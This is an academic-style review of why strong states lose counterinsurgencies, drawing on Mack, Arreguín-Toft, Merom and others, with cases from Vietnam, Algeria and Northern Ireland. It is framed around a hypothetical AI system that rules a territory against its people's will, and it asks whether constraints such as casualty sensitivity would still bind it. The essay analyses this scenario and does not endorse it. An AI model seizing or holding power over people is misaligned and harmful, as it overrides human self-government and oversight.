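# Resolve, casualty sensitivity and regime type in counterinsurgent defeat, and what they imply for an AI occupier

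## Small wars and the record of defeat by weaker opponents

An asymmetric conflict is a war in which one side has far greater material power than the other. The stronger side wins most such wars, but it has lost often enough, especially since 1945, for political scientists to treat its defeats as a puzzle. Mack (1975) used Indochina to introduce the puzzle in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, an article that later writers still argue with.

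France ruled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000. After 1946 the Vietminh, a nationalist movement under communist leadership, fought a guerrilla war against the French. By 1954 France had nearly 200,000 troops there but still lost the country. The United States later sent 500,000 troops to Vietnam, and it too withdrew within twenty years of the French defeat.

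The comparison shows that superiority in men and equipment is not enough to win. It does not show that extra troops cause defeat, because governments reinforce the wars that are going badly, and the original 15,000 had faced no opponent comparable to the Vietminh.

### Terms

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) define an insurgency as a long violent struggle by a non-state group against the ruling power, for political ends such as independence or greater autonomy. Insurgents usually fight as guerrillas, in small mobile groups that strike and run, avoid direct battle where they can, and try to win over at least part of the civilian population. The counterinsurgent is the state or other ruling power that fights them.

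A counterinsurgent that fights outside its homeland, as France and the United States did in Vietnam, is an occupier. Its army can withdraw to the home country, which Mack calls the metropolis. A government fighting rebels in its own provinces cannot do this. Nor can a settler regime, in which a minority rules the contested territory, lives there and has no other country to go to.

Resolve is the willingness to keep accepting losses for a goal, as distinct from the ability to fight. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, uses "resolve" and "interest" interchangeably, arguing that the side with more at stake will always be more determined. The two are worth distinguishing because a government can keep fighting for its reputation long after the territory has stopped mattering to it.

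The literature often describes two ways of losing resolve. Casualty sensitivity is how much support for a war falls as one's own soldiers are killed or wounded. War-weariness is the decline in support as time passes and burdens of every kind accumulate, including taxes and conscription. Either can end a war only through a domestic audience, the people who can punish or remove a leader for the war's burdens. This audience is the voters in a democracy and the elites of a party, army or ruling family in an autocracy. Regime type is the distinction between democracies and autocracies, which researchers often measure with the Polity score, a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

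### Success without battlefield victory

None of the insurgents in Mack's cases could invade the home country of the power they were fighting, so they could not disarm it. Even if they had killed every soldier it sent, it could have raised more, and the only limits on how many were political. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up about a quarter of one per cent of the American population.

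The insurgents could make the war politically impossible to continue. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger's summary from 1969, "The guerrilla wins if he does not lose." At Dien Bien Phu in 1954 the Vietminh destroyed a garrison that made up about 3 per cent of French forces in Indochina, and the French government could not afterwards find the support to mobilise more. The Tet offensive of 1968 was a heavy defeat for the communist side in terms of deaths, but it also led Washington to refuse its generals' request for reinforcements for the first time, in this case another 200,000 men.

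For this reason, scholars who compile lists of insurgencies usually record how each war ended politically and ignore who won the battles. Lyall and Wilson give the counterinsurgent a win if it destroys the insurgent organisation or ends the war without making political concessions. They record a draw if it grants some of the insurgents' demands, and a loss if it grants all or nearly all of them. The Philippine government's suppression of the Huk rebellion between 1946 and 1951 counts as a win. Colombia's settlement with the M-19 guerrillas, who disarmed and became a political party, is a draw, and Britain's withdrawal from Aden in 1967 is a loss.

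### The long-run record

The most widely quoted figures on asymmetric wars come from Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars*, which shares its title with the earlier article. Arreguín-Toft measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces at the start of the war. A war counts as asymmetric if the strong side's product is at least ten times the weak side's. Arreguín-Toft then halves the strong side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere, so the effective threshold is five to one.

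Many wars far exceed that threshold. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million under arms, while North Vietnam had 19 million and 256,000. The ratio is roughly fifty to one even after the halving. The measure is crude because it leaves out wealth and the quality of weapons, but researchers can apply it to 1820 as well as to 1970.

| Period | Number of wars | Share won by the weaker side |
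|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |
| All, 1800–2003 | 200 | 28.5% |

The overall share of wars that the stronger side lost is surprising given the odds, but the rise in that share over time is harder to explain. The stronger side was at least five times stronger in every period, so the ratio of power alone cannot explain why its rate of failure rose fourfold.

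The total also includes Afghanistan and Iraq, which are too recent for the table's last period. The four periods account for all 57 of the weaker side's victories, so both wars must be counted in the total as victories for the stronger side. The Taliban's return to power in 2021 reversed that result for Afghanistan.

Lyall and Wilson found a similar shift in a list of 286 guerrilla wars between 1800 and 2005. Great powers defeated insurgents in 81 per cent of cases before the First World War and in 40 per cent after it. For other states the figures were 80 and 33 per cent. Draws count as failures in these figures. The list is surely incomplete for the nineteenth century, because some insurgent groups and the societies around them were wiped out and left little record. But the missing cases would be state victories, so including them would widen the gap between the two periods.

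### Why other data show governments winning

In *Does Warfare Matter?*, Balcells and Kalyvas (2014) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. They sorted 147 civil wars fought between 1944 and 2004 into three types by how the two sides fought. In irregular wars, which are insurgencies in the sense used above, lightly armed rebels face a regular army. In conventional civil wars, both sides have heavy weapons and hold front lines. In symmetric non-conventional wars, both sides are poorly armed.

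Governments won 66 per cent of the irregular wars, rebels won 11 per cent, and 22 per cent ended in draws. Rebels did far better in conventional wars, winning about 40 per cent to the governments' 38 per cent. This evidence suggests that rebels resort to guerrilla warfare when they are weak, and that they usually lose because of that weakness.

Balcells and Kalyvas also suggest why so many people believe otherwise. Irregular wars last 113 months on average, against 40 for conventional ones, and observers mistake a government's failure to finish a war for defeat. The insurgent victories in China, Cuba and Vietnam are also better known than the many insurgencies that governments crushed. The result on outcomes is the weakest in their article, however. When they repeated the analysis on a second dataset with a lower death threshold, governments still won a smaller share of conventional wars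 than of irregular ones, but the difference in rebel victories was no longer statistically significant.

The gap between Balcells and Kalyvas's 11 per cent and Arreguín-Toft's 51 per cent is partly due to different definitions. Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. Counting the draws in Balcells and Kalyvas's irregular wars the same way raises the rebels' share of success from 11 to 33 per cent.

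The rest comes largely from the choice of wars. Arreguín-Toft's list includes wars between states that involved no insurgency, such as Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905 and Italy's by Ethiopia in 1896. Lyall and Wilson object to such pooling because the causes of victory may differ between types of war. Yet their own list contains only guerrilla wars, and governments still win well under half of those after 1918. Balcells and Kalyvas adopted Lyall and Wilson's rules for coding outcomes with some adjustments, so the two studies must differ mainly in which wars they count. Nearly half of Lyall and Wilson's cases appear in none of the four standard datasets they started from.

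The typical counterinsurgent in a list of civil wars is a government fighting on its own soil for its own survival, whereas Mack's cases are all wars fought by an outside power that could withdraw. A government's high rate of success against its own rebels is therefore poor evidence of how occupiers fare.

### Statistical ideas in the dispute

Much of the argument over these defeats is about whether a correlation is causal or the result of confounding, in which a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Lyall's *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* (2010) points out that democracies typically fight insurgents abroad, as occupiers, while most autocracies fight them at home. If occupiers lose more often whatever their regime type, democracies will have the worse record even if democracy itself does no harm. Confounding can also make democracies look more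 effective than they are. Zhukov compared about 200 insurgencies since the early 1800s and found that democracies had been more successful than autocracies, but that wealth, industrial output and military spending explained this better than political institutions did. The size of the advantage depended heavily on whether success was defined as containing an insurgency or as something stricter.

Selection bias distorts which cases enter the data. *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight*, a study of regime type and insurgency, starts from the fact that people consider their chances before they take up arms. A government so formidable or so well liked that nobody rebels against it never appears in a list of wars, so the list omits its success in avoiding rebellion.

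Matching is one remedy for confounding. Researchers pair each war fought by a democracy with a similar war fought by an autocracy, using features such as the state's power, the terrain and whether the counterinsurgent was an occupier, and compare outcomes only within the matched set. Matching can balance only measured features, so if democracies also differ in some way that no dataset records, the bias from that difference remains.

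Researchers who study how long wars last often report a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which ongoing wars end at a given moment, and the ratio compares that rate between two groups. If the hazard ratio for democracies relative to autocracies is 2, democracies' ongoing wars end at twice the rate of autocracies' at any point, so they tend to be shorter. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means democracies' wars tend to be longer.

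Arreguín-Toft's figure of 51.2 per cent for victories by the weaker side in 1950–1999 comes from 22 wars out of 43. If those wars are treated as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 37 to 65 per cent, which is too wide to show whether the weaker side now wins more often than it loses. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The same calculation for 1800–1849 gives about 5 to 27 per cent. The two ranges do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise.

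A null result means that a test found no statistically detectable effect, which does not prove that there is none. If the confidence interval for democracy's hazard ratio runs from 0.9 to 1.1, any effect on the rate at which wars end is probably small. If it runs from 0.5 to 2, the result is also null, but democracy could be halving that rate or doubling it. Wide intervals are hard to avoid with only a few hundred insurgencies in two centuries, and far fewer that involve democracies.

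### The rival explanations

Mack attributes strong states' defeats by weaker opponents to interest asymmetry. The weak side fights for survival and the strong side for something less, so the strong side loses the political will to fight first. Others blame democracy itself, because voters dislike casualties, a free press reports them, and leaders who want to stay in office must respond. Lyall and Wilson point to occupation and to mechanisation, an army's reliance on vehicles, which they measure by the number of soldiers per vehicle. They argue that mechanised troops learn too little about local people to tell insurgents from civilians. Arreguín-Toft holds that strategy decides the outcome, and that the strong side tends to lose when it answers guerrilla warfare with conventional attack.

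These explanations lead to different predictions about an AI occupier, meaning a hypothetical AI system or group of systems that rules a territory against its people's will. If it had no domestic audience, casualty sensitivity or war-weariness, would anything that has forced human occupiers to withdraw still work against it?

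## Why unequal stakes could defeat the stronger side

### From limited war to withdrawal

Mack concludes that the war is total for the insurgents and limited for the occupier, because the occupier is already in the insurgents' country and they cannot invade the occupier's. If the insurgents lose, they are killed or live under foreign rule, whereas a defeated occupier's army goes home to a country about as safe as it was before.

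Under occupation, a common enemy can unite groups that would otherwise fight each other, and both leaders and neighbours turn on anyone who dissents. Many of the insurgent movements called themselves national liberation fronts. Mack mentions Malaya as an exception, because a deep division separated the mainly Chinese guerrillas from the Malays. Malaya is also one of the places where the guerrillas lost.

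Nothing comparable unites the home country. Mack contrasts the United States during the Vietnam War with Britain in the Second World War, when the parties suspended elections and governed in coalition. In a limited war it is reasonable to ask whether the money for fighter aircraft would be better spent on housing, which nobody in London could seriously have asked in 1940. The war's supporters therefore have to compete with everyone else for money, soldiers and political attention.

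Mack distinguishes the direct costs of such a war (dead soldiers and destroyed equipment) from its indirect costs, which are psychological and political. Direct costs help the guerrillas only when they lead to political ones. A government that sends more troops may have to raise taxes, introduce conscription or cut welfare projects, and inflation will probably follow. People accept these burdens if they believe the country's survival depends on them, but otherwise the groups that bear them begin to question their purpose.

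Soldiers also ask whether a war is worth fighting. American troops fought well in the Second World War, but the last years of the war in Vietnam brought mutinies, desertion, widespread drug use and the murder of officers who ordered dangerous patrols. Some senior officers wanted to withdraw from Vietnam before the army's morale collapsed completely.

Mack thinks that even moral outrage depends on the stakes. His example is that the Allied fire-bombing of Dresden caused no outcry in Britain, whereas napalm and the bombing of villages in Vietnam caused a great deal in America. This overstates the contrast, because a few people in Britain, including Bishop George Bell in the House of Lords, did object to the bombing of German cities. The two wars were also a generation apart, and television had arrived in between. Still, people plausibly judge brutal methods more leniently when they fear for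 their own survival.

If the war is decided by the political damage it does to the occupier at home, the insurgents should want the occupier to send more troops. An occupier that spreads its forces out to hold territory leaves each post open to attack, and one that concentrates them gives up the land in between. Reinforcements would solve this military problem, but they add to the political damage at home. Withdrawing troops to quiet the opposition there makes the military problem worse.

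In the last step of Mack's account, division at home ends the war. The argument about the war uses up time and goodwill that the government needs for its other aims, and the factions against the war gain strength until the government has to concede, as France did in Algeria. Mack treats general war-weariness among the population as secondary, and he does not mean that leaders come to think the war wrong.

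### Structure and regime type

None of these steps requires voters. Mack argues that politics under any system is a conflict over resources, so a long limited war will tend to divide any occupier. The quarrel is public in a democracy, while in an autocracy it takes place mostly within the ruling elite. This happened in Portugal's dictatorship, where younger technocrats saw the country's future in Europe rather than in its African wars.

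Mack concedes that openness affects how far opposition spreads. American bombing created more refugees in Laos than in Vietnam, yet the war in Laos attracted far less controversy because the authorities kept reporters out of the battle zones. A government that can hide the harm a war does can therefore limit opposition to it, but in Mack's view it cannot remove the cause of that opposition, which lies in the unequal relationship between the two sides.

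The Soviet successes in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 are poor counterexamples to this argument. Soviet troops crushed resistance in both countries before losses could accumulate. The stakes were also high for Moscow, which feared that the revolts would spread to its other satellites and eventually to the Soviet Union itself. Either the speed or the high stakes could explain the outcome, without autocracy playing a part.

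Mack's main evidence for the last step is that the war was deeply divisive in every case where the insurgents won. This evidence is limited because it covers only the insurgents' victories. To show that division causes withdrawal, one also needs to know how often divided occupiers won. Most colonial wars of conquest were short and met little opposition at home, but Mack names the Boer War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–22 as British wars that were long, bitter and controversial. The contrast supports the idea that long wars breed opposition. But Britain won the Boer War despite this opposition and gave up most of Ireland, so opposition at home cannot have settled the outcome by itself.

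### Willingness to suffer

The argument also assumes that insurgents will bear far heavier losses than the occupier. Mack takes this point from *War power and the willingness to suffer* (Rosen, 1972), which considers each side's willingness to suffer as well as its power. A weak side can make up for its lack of power if it will accept losses that the strong side will not. Rosen quotes Ho Chi Minh, the leader of North Vietnam, predicting that the Americans would kill ten of his people for every soldier they lost, "but it is they who will tire first".

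Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, estimated how many Vietnamese communist soldiers were killed in the war. The official American figure was 950,765 between 1965 and 1974, which is almost certainly too high because officers had good reason to exaggerate and counted some civilians as soldiers. Mueller reduced it to between 500,000 and 600,000, similar to the half a million that the North Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap admitted to in 1969.

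The United States lost 46,498 soldiers in battle over the same years, so 11 to 13 communists died for every American. That ratio is close to Ho's prediction, although the South Vietnamese army also did much of the fighting and lost about 220,000 men.

To compare these losses with those in other wars, Mueller divided them by the population behind the communist war effort. He put this at 20 million, counting all of North Vietnam and the Southerners loyal to it. The figures for other countries come from a list of 100 international wars since 1816, in which hardly any participant lost even 2 per cent of its population in battle.

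| Belligerent | War | Battle deaths as share of pre-war population |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | Chaco War, 1932–35 | 5.6% |
| Soviet Union | Second World War | 4.4% |
| Germany | Second World War | 4.4% |
| France | First World War | 3.3% |
| Vietnamese communists | Vietnam War | 2.5–3% |
| Japan | Second World War | 1.4% |
| United States | Second World War | 0.3% |
| China and North Korea combined | Korean War | under 0.2% |

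The United States lost 0.02 per cent of its population in Vietnam. The communists lost roughly a hundred times that share, yet the Americans left. The result does not depend much on the choice of 20 million as the population base. If the base is all 30 million Vietnamese, the communist share is still 1.7 to 2 per cent, more than Japan lost before it surrendered.

These numbers are good evidence that the two sides differed enormously in what they would bear, but they fit Mack's explanation of that difference less well. As Mueller points out, the United States was not trying to overthrow the government in Hanoi. North Vietnam could have stopped fighting in the South, kept its own state, and tried again later. Communist governments had accepted similar bargains in Korea in 1953 and in Indochina in 1954. Mueller finds it puzzling that the Vietnamese communists accepted nearly unprecedented losses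 for a goal that was "far from central" to their survival as a nation.

The communists' organisation and beliefs seem to be part of the answer. Konrad Kellen used extensive interviews with prisoners to study communist morale for the Rand Corporation, a research institute. He found that the communists firmly believed they could not lose, felt a deep personal hatred of the United States, and held group self-criticism sessions meant to remove the fear of death. Mueller thinks that signs of weakening American support encouraged the North, but that it would probably have fought on without them.

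A defender of Mack can reply that guerrillas from the South were fighting an army on their own soil, and that the North seemed to fear an invasion in the early years. Leaders who regarded Vietnam as one country would also not have accepted half of it. These points are reasonable, but they make the stakes depend on what people believed and wanted. Foreign occupation may make extreme resolve more likely, but it does not guarantee it, and people can show the same resolve when their state is not at risk of being destroyed.

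### A model of staying or leaving

A simple formula, though not one Mack wrote down, shows how the parts of his argument fit together. *Why Wars End* (Oberst 1992), a study written at the US Army War College, treats the end of a war as a decision in which each side weighs what it might gain by fighting on against the cost. Public support, the capacity to mobilise and other proposed influences all act through the probability of an outcome, its value, and the cost of reaching it. Oberst applies this to wars between states, but the same reasoning works for an occupier that decides each year whether to stay.

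The model has four quantities:

- V is how much more the occupier values the insurgents' collapse than its own withdrawal.
- p is the chance that the insurgents collapse in the coming year if the occupier stays.
- c is the cost of holding on for that year.
- b is the benefit of holding on for that year, such as revenue or the use of a naval base.

Count withdrawal as zero. Staying for one more year then brings an expected gain of pV from a possible collapse, plus the benefit b, minus the cost c. The occupier stays as long as

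pV + b ≥ c

which is the same as requiring that p be at least (c − b)/V.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 100, b is zero and the yearly cost is 20. Of that cost, 4 is material (pay, equipment and soldiers lost) and 16 is political (protest, lost votes or elite support, and other plans the government has to drop). The occupier then stays only if it sees at least a 20 per cent chance of collapse in the coming year. Political costs account for most of that threshold, since the material cost alone would put it at 4 per cent.

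At exactly 20 per cent the occupier is indifferent. It would wait five years on average for the collapse and give up 20 each year, so it would expect to give up 100 to gain something worth 100.

The rule looks only one year ahead, but if the four quantities never change, it is also correct for an occupier that plans decades in advance. If staying this year is not worth the money and lives it would take, staying in a later year will not be either, so the occupier has nothing to wait for. Money already spent and lives already lost do not count, because the occupier cannot recover them by staying.

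Each part of Mack's argument corresponds to one of these quantities. The occupier's survival is not at stake, so V is low. Insurgents who hide and avoid open battle keep p low. The quarrel at home raises c. None of the three is enough to make the occupier leave without the others, because an occupier with little to gain will still stay if victory looks near or if the war places almost no burden on it.

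The insurgents face a similar decision, which shows why unequal stakes matter so much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they value the occupier's departure at 1,000 and lose 100 a year by fighting. Their yearly losses are five times the occupier's, yet they will fight on if they see a 10 per cent chance that the occupier leaves within the year. The occupier needs a 20 per cent chance that the insurgents collapse to stay.

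In the model, reinforcements can also make an occupier more likely to win but give it less reason to continue. If an occupier puts the chance that the insurgency will collapse at 15 per cent, staying is worth 15 minus 20, a loss of 5. Doubling its army raises the chance to 25 per cent but also doubles the yearly cost to 40, so staying is then worth 25 minus 40, a loss of 15.

That result depends on the political cost rising as fast as the number of troops. If the larger army had raised the total cost only from 20 to 28, the loss would have shrunk from 5 to 3 and the reinforcement would have been worthwhile. Mack argues that escalation raises political costs, and the histories of Algeria and Vietnam fit that claim, but he does not measure how steeply those costs rise.

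The decision to stay also depends on leaders' estimate of p. According to Mueller, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, saw a fifty-fifty chance at the end of 1965 of success by early 1967. In the invented example, that would be more than enough to justify staying. Mueller argues that such estimates were reasonable at the time, because almost no country in the previous 150 years had absorbed the losses that the United States could inflict. The occupier in the model can make a sensible decision and still be wrong, and it may need years of fighting to find out.

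Material strength still affects p. In *Who Wins Wars?*, Federle, Rohner and Schularick studied more than 700 disputes between states and used swings in commodity prices to isolate the effect of unexpected income. Governments that received a windfall spent more on their armed forces and became considerably more likely to win. Money may help less against an enemy who hides than against another state, but there is no reason to think it doesn't help at all.

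The formula's most serious simplification of Mack's argument is that it treats the occupier as a single person weighing losses against gains. In Mack's account, nobody does this for the whole country. Different factions bear different losses, and policy changes when one coalition becomes stronger than another. A government may stay long after the war has stopped being worthwhile for the nation, because the people in charge do not bear the losses. The formula reduces this whole struggle to one number, the political cost of 16.

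The model also treats p and c as fixed, although each side influences them. Insurgents who learn that protest is growing in the occupier's capital have a reason to hold out a little longer, which lowers p, and to stage attacks that will make news there, which raises c. An occupier that is unsure about p may sensibly stay for a year below the threshold to learn more. The occupier in the model can only stay or leave, but real occupiers can also offer autonomy, share power or hand the fighting to a local ally.

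Foreign governments are missing as well. The Netherlands fought nationalists in Indonesia after 1945, and the critical pressure on it came from the United States, which threatened to cut off Dutch Marshall Plan aid. Britain faced little outside pressure over its war against the Mau Mau rebels in Kenya. Mack accepts that such pressure can be very important but says no general theory can predict it, because it depends on the international politics of the time. In the model, an aid threat would raise c, so an occupier with a perfectly united public could still face a cost high enough to make it leave.

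### Two forecasts from 1974

Mack finished the main text of the article before a military coup brought down the Portuguese dictatorship in April 1974, and added a conclusion afterwards. In the conclusion, he forecast that Portugal would withdraw from its African wars and Britain from Northern Ireland. Both conflicts were still going on, but he wrote that the only remaining questions were when and how to withdraw.

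Portugal did leave, and Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique and Angola were all independent by the end of 1975. This was not difficult to forecast by the time Mack wrote the conclusion, since Portugal's new leader, General António de Spínola, already no longer thought the war was winnable. Mack deserves more credit for the main text, where he argued before the coup that the wars were dividing the elite of a dictatorship, while other writers were citing Portugal as proof that closed regimes could keep fighting.

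Britain did not leave Northern Ireland, though in 1974 Mack had good reasons to expect it to. The British government had run out of political initiatives, campaigns for withdrawal were winning support from very different parts of the public, and the Irish Republican Army (IRA) was undefeated and able to step up its attacks. But the army's operation there continued until 2007, and the territory is still part of the United Kingdom. Under the 1998 agreement, it can leave only if a majority there votes for it.

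The failure matters because the IRA did what Mack thought insurgents had to do, staying undefeated for more than twenty years and continuing to inflict losses. Mack had written that if insurgents could keep this up, the balance of political forces in the home country would "inevitably" shift towards the anti-war factions, but in Britain it never shifted far enough. Kissinger's maxim that the guerrilla wins by not losing also fails in this case, unless a share in a regional government counts as victory.

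The model can explain the outcome. Northern Ireland was legally part of the British state, and most of its people wanted it to stay there. A sudden departure might have started a civil war next door to Britain. All of this raises V or b, and an occupier with a large enough b can stay indefinitely even if it sees no chance of victory. Mack's article includes the hypothesis that the more important an occupier's interests in a territory are, the more strongly it will resist leaving.

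But these facts about Northern Ireland were already well known in 1974, and Mack still expected withdrawal. If the analyst can decide only afterwards that an interest was large, the theory will fit any result. Mack acknowledged part of this problem, admitting that "interest" and "faction" are hard to measure and that there are too few asymmetric conflicts for ordinary statistical tests. He presented his argument as a framework for studying cases, not as a model to apply mechanically. That description is fair, though it fits badly with the word "inevitably".

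### Power, duration and change over time

Arreguín-Toft reduces Mack's theory to a causal chain in which greater relative power leads to a weaker interest in the war, weaker interest makes leaders politically vulnerable, and vulnerability leads to defeat. He mainly disputes the first step, that greater power leads to weaker interest. He accepts much of the rest, and agrees that Mack's theory appears to explain the American defeat in Vietnam well.

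He argues that power is a poor guide to interest. Britain at the end of the nineteenth century was vastly stronger than the two small Boer republics in southern Africa, but it convinced itself that the empire depended on India, India on the sea route around the Cape, and the route on holding Cape Colony, which would not be safe while the republics remained independent. American leaders reasoned similarly about falling dominoes in South-East Asia. Mueller recounts a near-consensus in Washington in 1965 that South Vietnam was vital to American interests. A strong state can also become more determined once it is in a war, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

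Mack partly answers this. Governments will always declare that a vital interest is at stake, and for Mack it hardly matters whether they are right. The outcome depends on what the war's domestic opponents believe is at stake and how much political strength they have. American leaders may have thought Vietnam vital, but they never mobilised the country as if its survival were in question, and a growing part of the public disagreed with them. This is a good reply, and it preserves the claim that strong states are politically vulnerable. But it means that one cannot work out each side's resolve in advance by comparing populations and armies, and must instead find out what people in the home country think about that particular war.

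Arreguín-Toft also objects that political vulnerability takes time to have an effect, and that the theory does not explain why some asymmetric wars last for years while others end in weeks. Mack's answer was that guerrilla warfare prolongs them, which fits Balcells and Kalyvas's figures for irregular civil wars. Arreguín-Toft responds that weak sides do not always choose guerrilla warfare, and that some guerrillas lose quickly.

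Both points are true, but they show only that the theory is incomplete. Mack explicitly took the insurgents' survival as given and asked what happens next. In the model's terms, the theory covers V and c but very little of p. This limits its use for predicting a war's outcome at the start, because a forecaster first needs to know whether the insurgents will last long enough for politics in the home country to matter.

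The remaining objection is that if a large gap in power leads to defeat by weakening the stronger side's interest in the war, wars with similarly large gaps should turn out similarly in every period. But the weaker side's share of victories rose fourfold between the early nineteenth century and the late twentieth, and the guerrilla wars Lyall and Wilson studied show a similar change.

One could reply that Arreguín-Toft does not hold power quite constant, since his list sets only a minimum gap in power. If the gaps were wider in later wars, Mack's theory would predict more upsets. Someone would still have to show that the gaps widened enough to explain a fourfold rise.

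Another reply is that the trend is not limited to asymmetric wars. Lindley and Schildkraut looked at 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991 and found that the side that started the war won 55 per cent of them. The figure was 43 per cent for the 47 wars since 1900, which implies roughly 70 per cent in the nineteenth century, and 33 per cent for the 23 wars since 1945. The state that starts a war is not always the stronger one, and 23 wars is a small sample. But if states that start wars now win less often in general, a theory of small wars does not have to explain the whole change.

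The best reply comes from Mack's own account of the colonial conquests. European armies won those wars quickly because their opponents met them in the open with inferior weapons, as the Sudanese did when the British defeated them at Omdurman in 1898. Later insurgents avoided open battle. Occupiers may have been just as vulnerable at home in 1898 as in 1968, but few of their opponents in the earlier wars lasted long enough to exploit it.

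This fits the trend, but does so by giving strategy a large role, as Arreguín-Toft wanted. He says his theory absorbs Mack's because it sets out the conditions under which political vulnerability leads to defeat. On this reading, how the insurgents fight does much to determine whether the war becomes long, and the stakes help determine which side gives up if it does.

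## Why democracies are thought to be worse at counterinsurgency

Mack expects a long limited war to divide any occupier, whatever its form of government. E. L. Katzenbach had earlier singled out democracies in a 1962 essay on the strategy of Mao Zedong, who led the Chinese communists through two decades of guerrilla war. Mao's forces gave up territory to gain time and used the time to win over the population. The premise, as Katzenbach describes it in a passage Mack quotes, is that if a whole people refuses to surrender, it can turn its resistance into a war of attrition that it will "eventually and inevitably" win.

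Katzenbach also claimed that a state with a legislature cannot sustain a war of attrition. Legislators have to vote money for the war year after year and explain to their constituents why it is not over. Guerrillas who cannot win battles can still make sure legislators have no progress to report.

The argument is plausible for France or the United States, but Mao's own wars do not support it. He fought imperial Japan and Chiang Kai-shek's one-party state, and no elected legislature could make either stop fighting.

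### Casualties suffered and brutality inflicted

*How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (Merom 2003) makes the most developed case that democracies are worse at counterinsurgency. Merom doubts that the side with more at stake tends to win. Rebels against ancient empires risked extermination, so on that view they should have been the most determined, yet they nearly always lost. The Kurds and the Tibetans have suffered at least as much as the Algerians did under France, yet still have no state. Merom accepts that insurgents need resolve to keep a war going, but traces the strong side's failure to its own society. He argues that modern democracies find it extremely difficult to increase the violence until the rebels give in, as empires and dictatorships can.

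Merom's theory uses three concepts. Instrumental dependence is how much a state relies on its society for the means to fight, above all soldiers. Normative difference is how far the state and its liberal citizens disagree about how much sacrifice and brutality a war can justify. Political relevance is how much influence those citizens have on policy. In Merom's account, the opposition to a war is a minority rather than the whole public, and it is often led by educated middle-class people who can get their views into newspapers and public debate.

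Merom then graphs a society's tolerance for losing its own soldiers against its tolerance for violence toward the enemy and the people around them. A society with no tolerance for one of these cannot win a ground war, however much it tolerates the other. Between these extremes, an army can trade one for the other. If it shells a village instead of searching it, fewer soldiers die but more civilians do. A curve marks the combinations that are enough to win, and a democracy in a war that does not threaten its survival usually falls short of it.

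A democratic government that sends conscripts to fight insurgents can lose public support through either their deaths or the methods it uses to prevent them. To keep losses down, it allows more firepower and harsher methods, and when news of these reaches home, people who had tolerated the casualties begin to object to the cause. The government can then scale down the war, which gives the insurgents the initiative, or deceive the public and suppress its critics. If it chooses suppression, the war starts to look like a threat to democracy at home, and people who cared little about the territory join the opposition.

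In the model of staying or leaving, an occupier's own dead raise the yearly cost, c. A ban on brutal methods lowers p, the chance of a collapse, but only if such methods work, which is disputed. Brutality that becomes public also raises c. An occupier with no soldiers to lose would not be constrained by casualties, but its use of brutality would still be constrained if people who could influence it cared how it behaved.

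### France in Algeria

Algeria was legally part of France. About a million settlers lived there among roughly nine million Muslims when the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt in November 1954. Merom chose the case partly because the insurgents were in a weak position. The French were far stronger throughout, and Algerian society was divided. The United States disliked the war but needed France as an ally, and the Soviet Union had little power in North Africa.

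In Algeria, French leaders wanted to avoid repeating Indochina, where they had kept the war away from French society. In the spring of 1953, only 54,000 of the 175,000 soldiers in the French land force in Indochina were French, and the United States was paying most of the war's cost. Many in Paris concluded that France had lost because the nation was never committed. So in 1956 the government of Guy Mollet, a Socialist who had campaigned on peace in Algeria, called up reservists and extended conscripts' service from 18 to 27 months. French forces in Algeria grew from about 57,000 at the start of the revolt to 400,000 in July 1956. That was nearly 1 per cent of the French population, about four times the share of its population that the United States later sent to Vietnam.

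In September 1955 about 400 reservists called up for Algeria refused to board their train at the Gare de Lyon in Paris, and 77 street demonstrations took place across 36 departments between April and June 1956. The protests soon faded, but the call-up had made Algeria a national issue. About a quarter of people polled in December 1955 named it as France's most important problem, and 63 per cent did so the following April. But when asked about their own family's most important problem, only 12 per cent mentioned Algeria, while 46 per cent mentioned money.

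The army had helped create that gap between national and personal concern. About 90 per cent of its soldiers manned static posts, while a mobile force of 30,000 to 40,000, including many Foreign Legionnaires, did most of the dangerous work. By 1961, some 200,000 Algerians were also fighting on the French side, several times the number of FLN fighters inside Algeria. Between 25,000 and 30,000 French soldiers died in eight years, about a third of them in accidents. Merom finds that the French debate about the war "never really focused" on battle casualties.

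It focused instead on torture. In January 1957, when the authorities had lost control of Algiers, the minister responsible for Algeria gave General Jacques Massu and his paratroopers full powers in the city. They quickly broke a general strike, and within nine months they had destroyed the FLN's network there. The campaign depended on fast intelligence, and the paratroopers obtained much of it by torture. Paul Teitgen, the city's police commissioner, estimated that more than 3,000 people disappeared during the campaign.

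The government had known about torture since at least March 1955, when Roger Wuillaume, a senior colonial official, reported that the practice was widespread and recommended allowing it under controlled conditions. The Battle of Algiers made it much more widely known, partly because French readers could easily identify with some of the victims. Maurice Audin, a mathematician from a settler family, vanished after his arrest. Ali Boumendjel, a French-trained lawyer, died in detention, supposedly by suicide.

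Some French officers and officials also protested. General Jacques de Bollardière asked to be relieved of his command in Algeria rather than use Massu's methods, and then explained his reasons in the news weekly *L'Express*. Teitgen, whom the Gestapo had tortured in the Second World War, resigned in September 1957. Henri Alleg's *La Question*, an account of his torture by paratroopers, sold about 65,000 copies before the authorities seized it.

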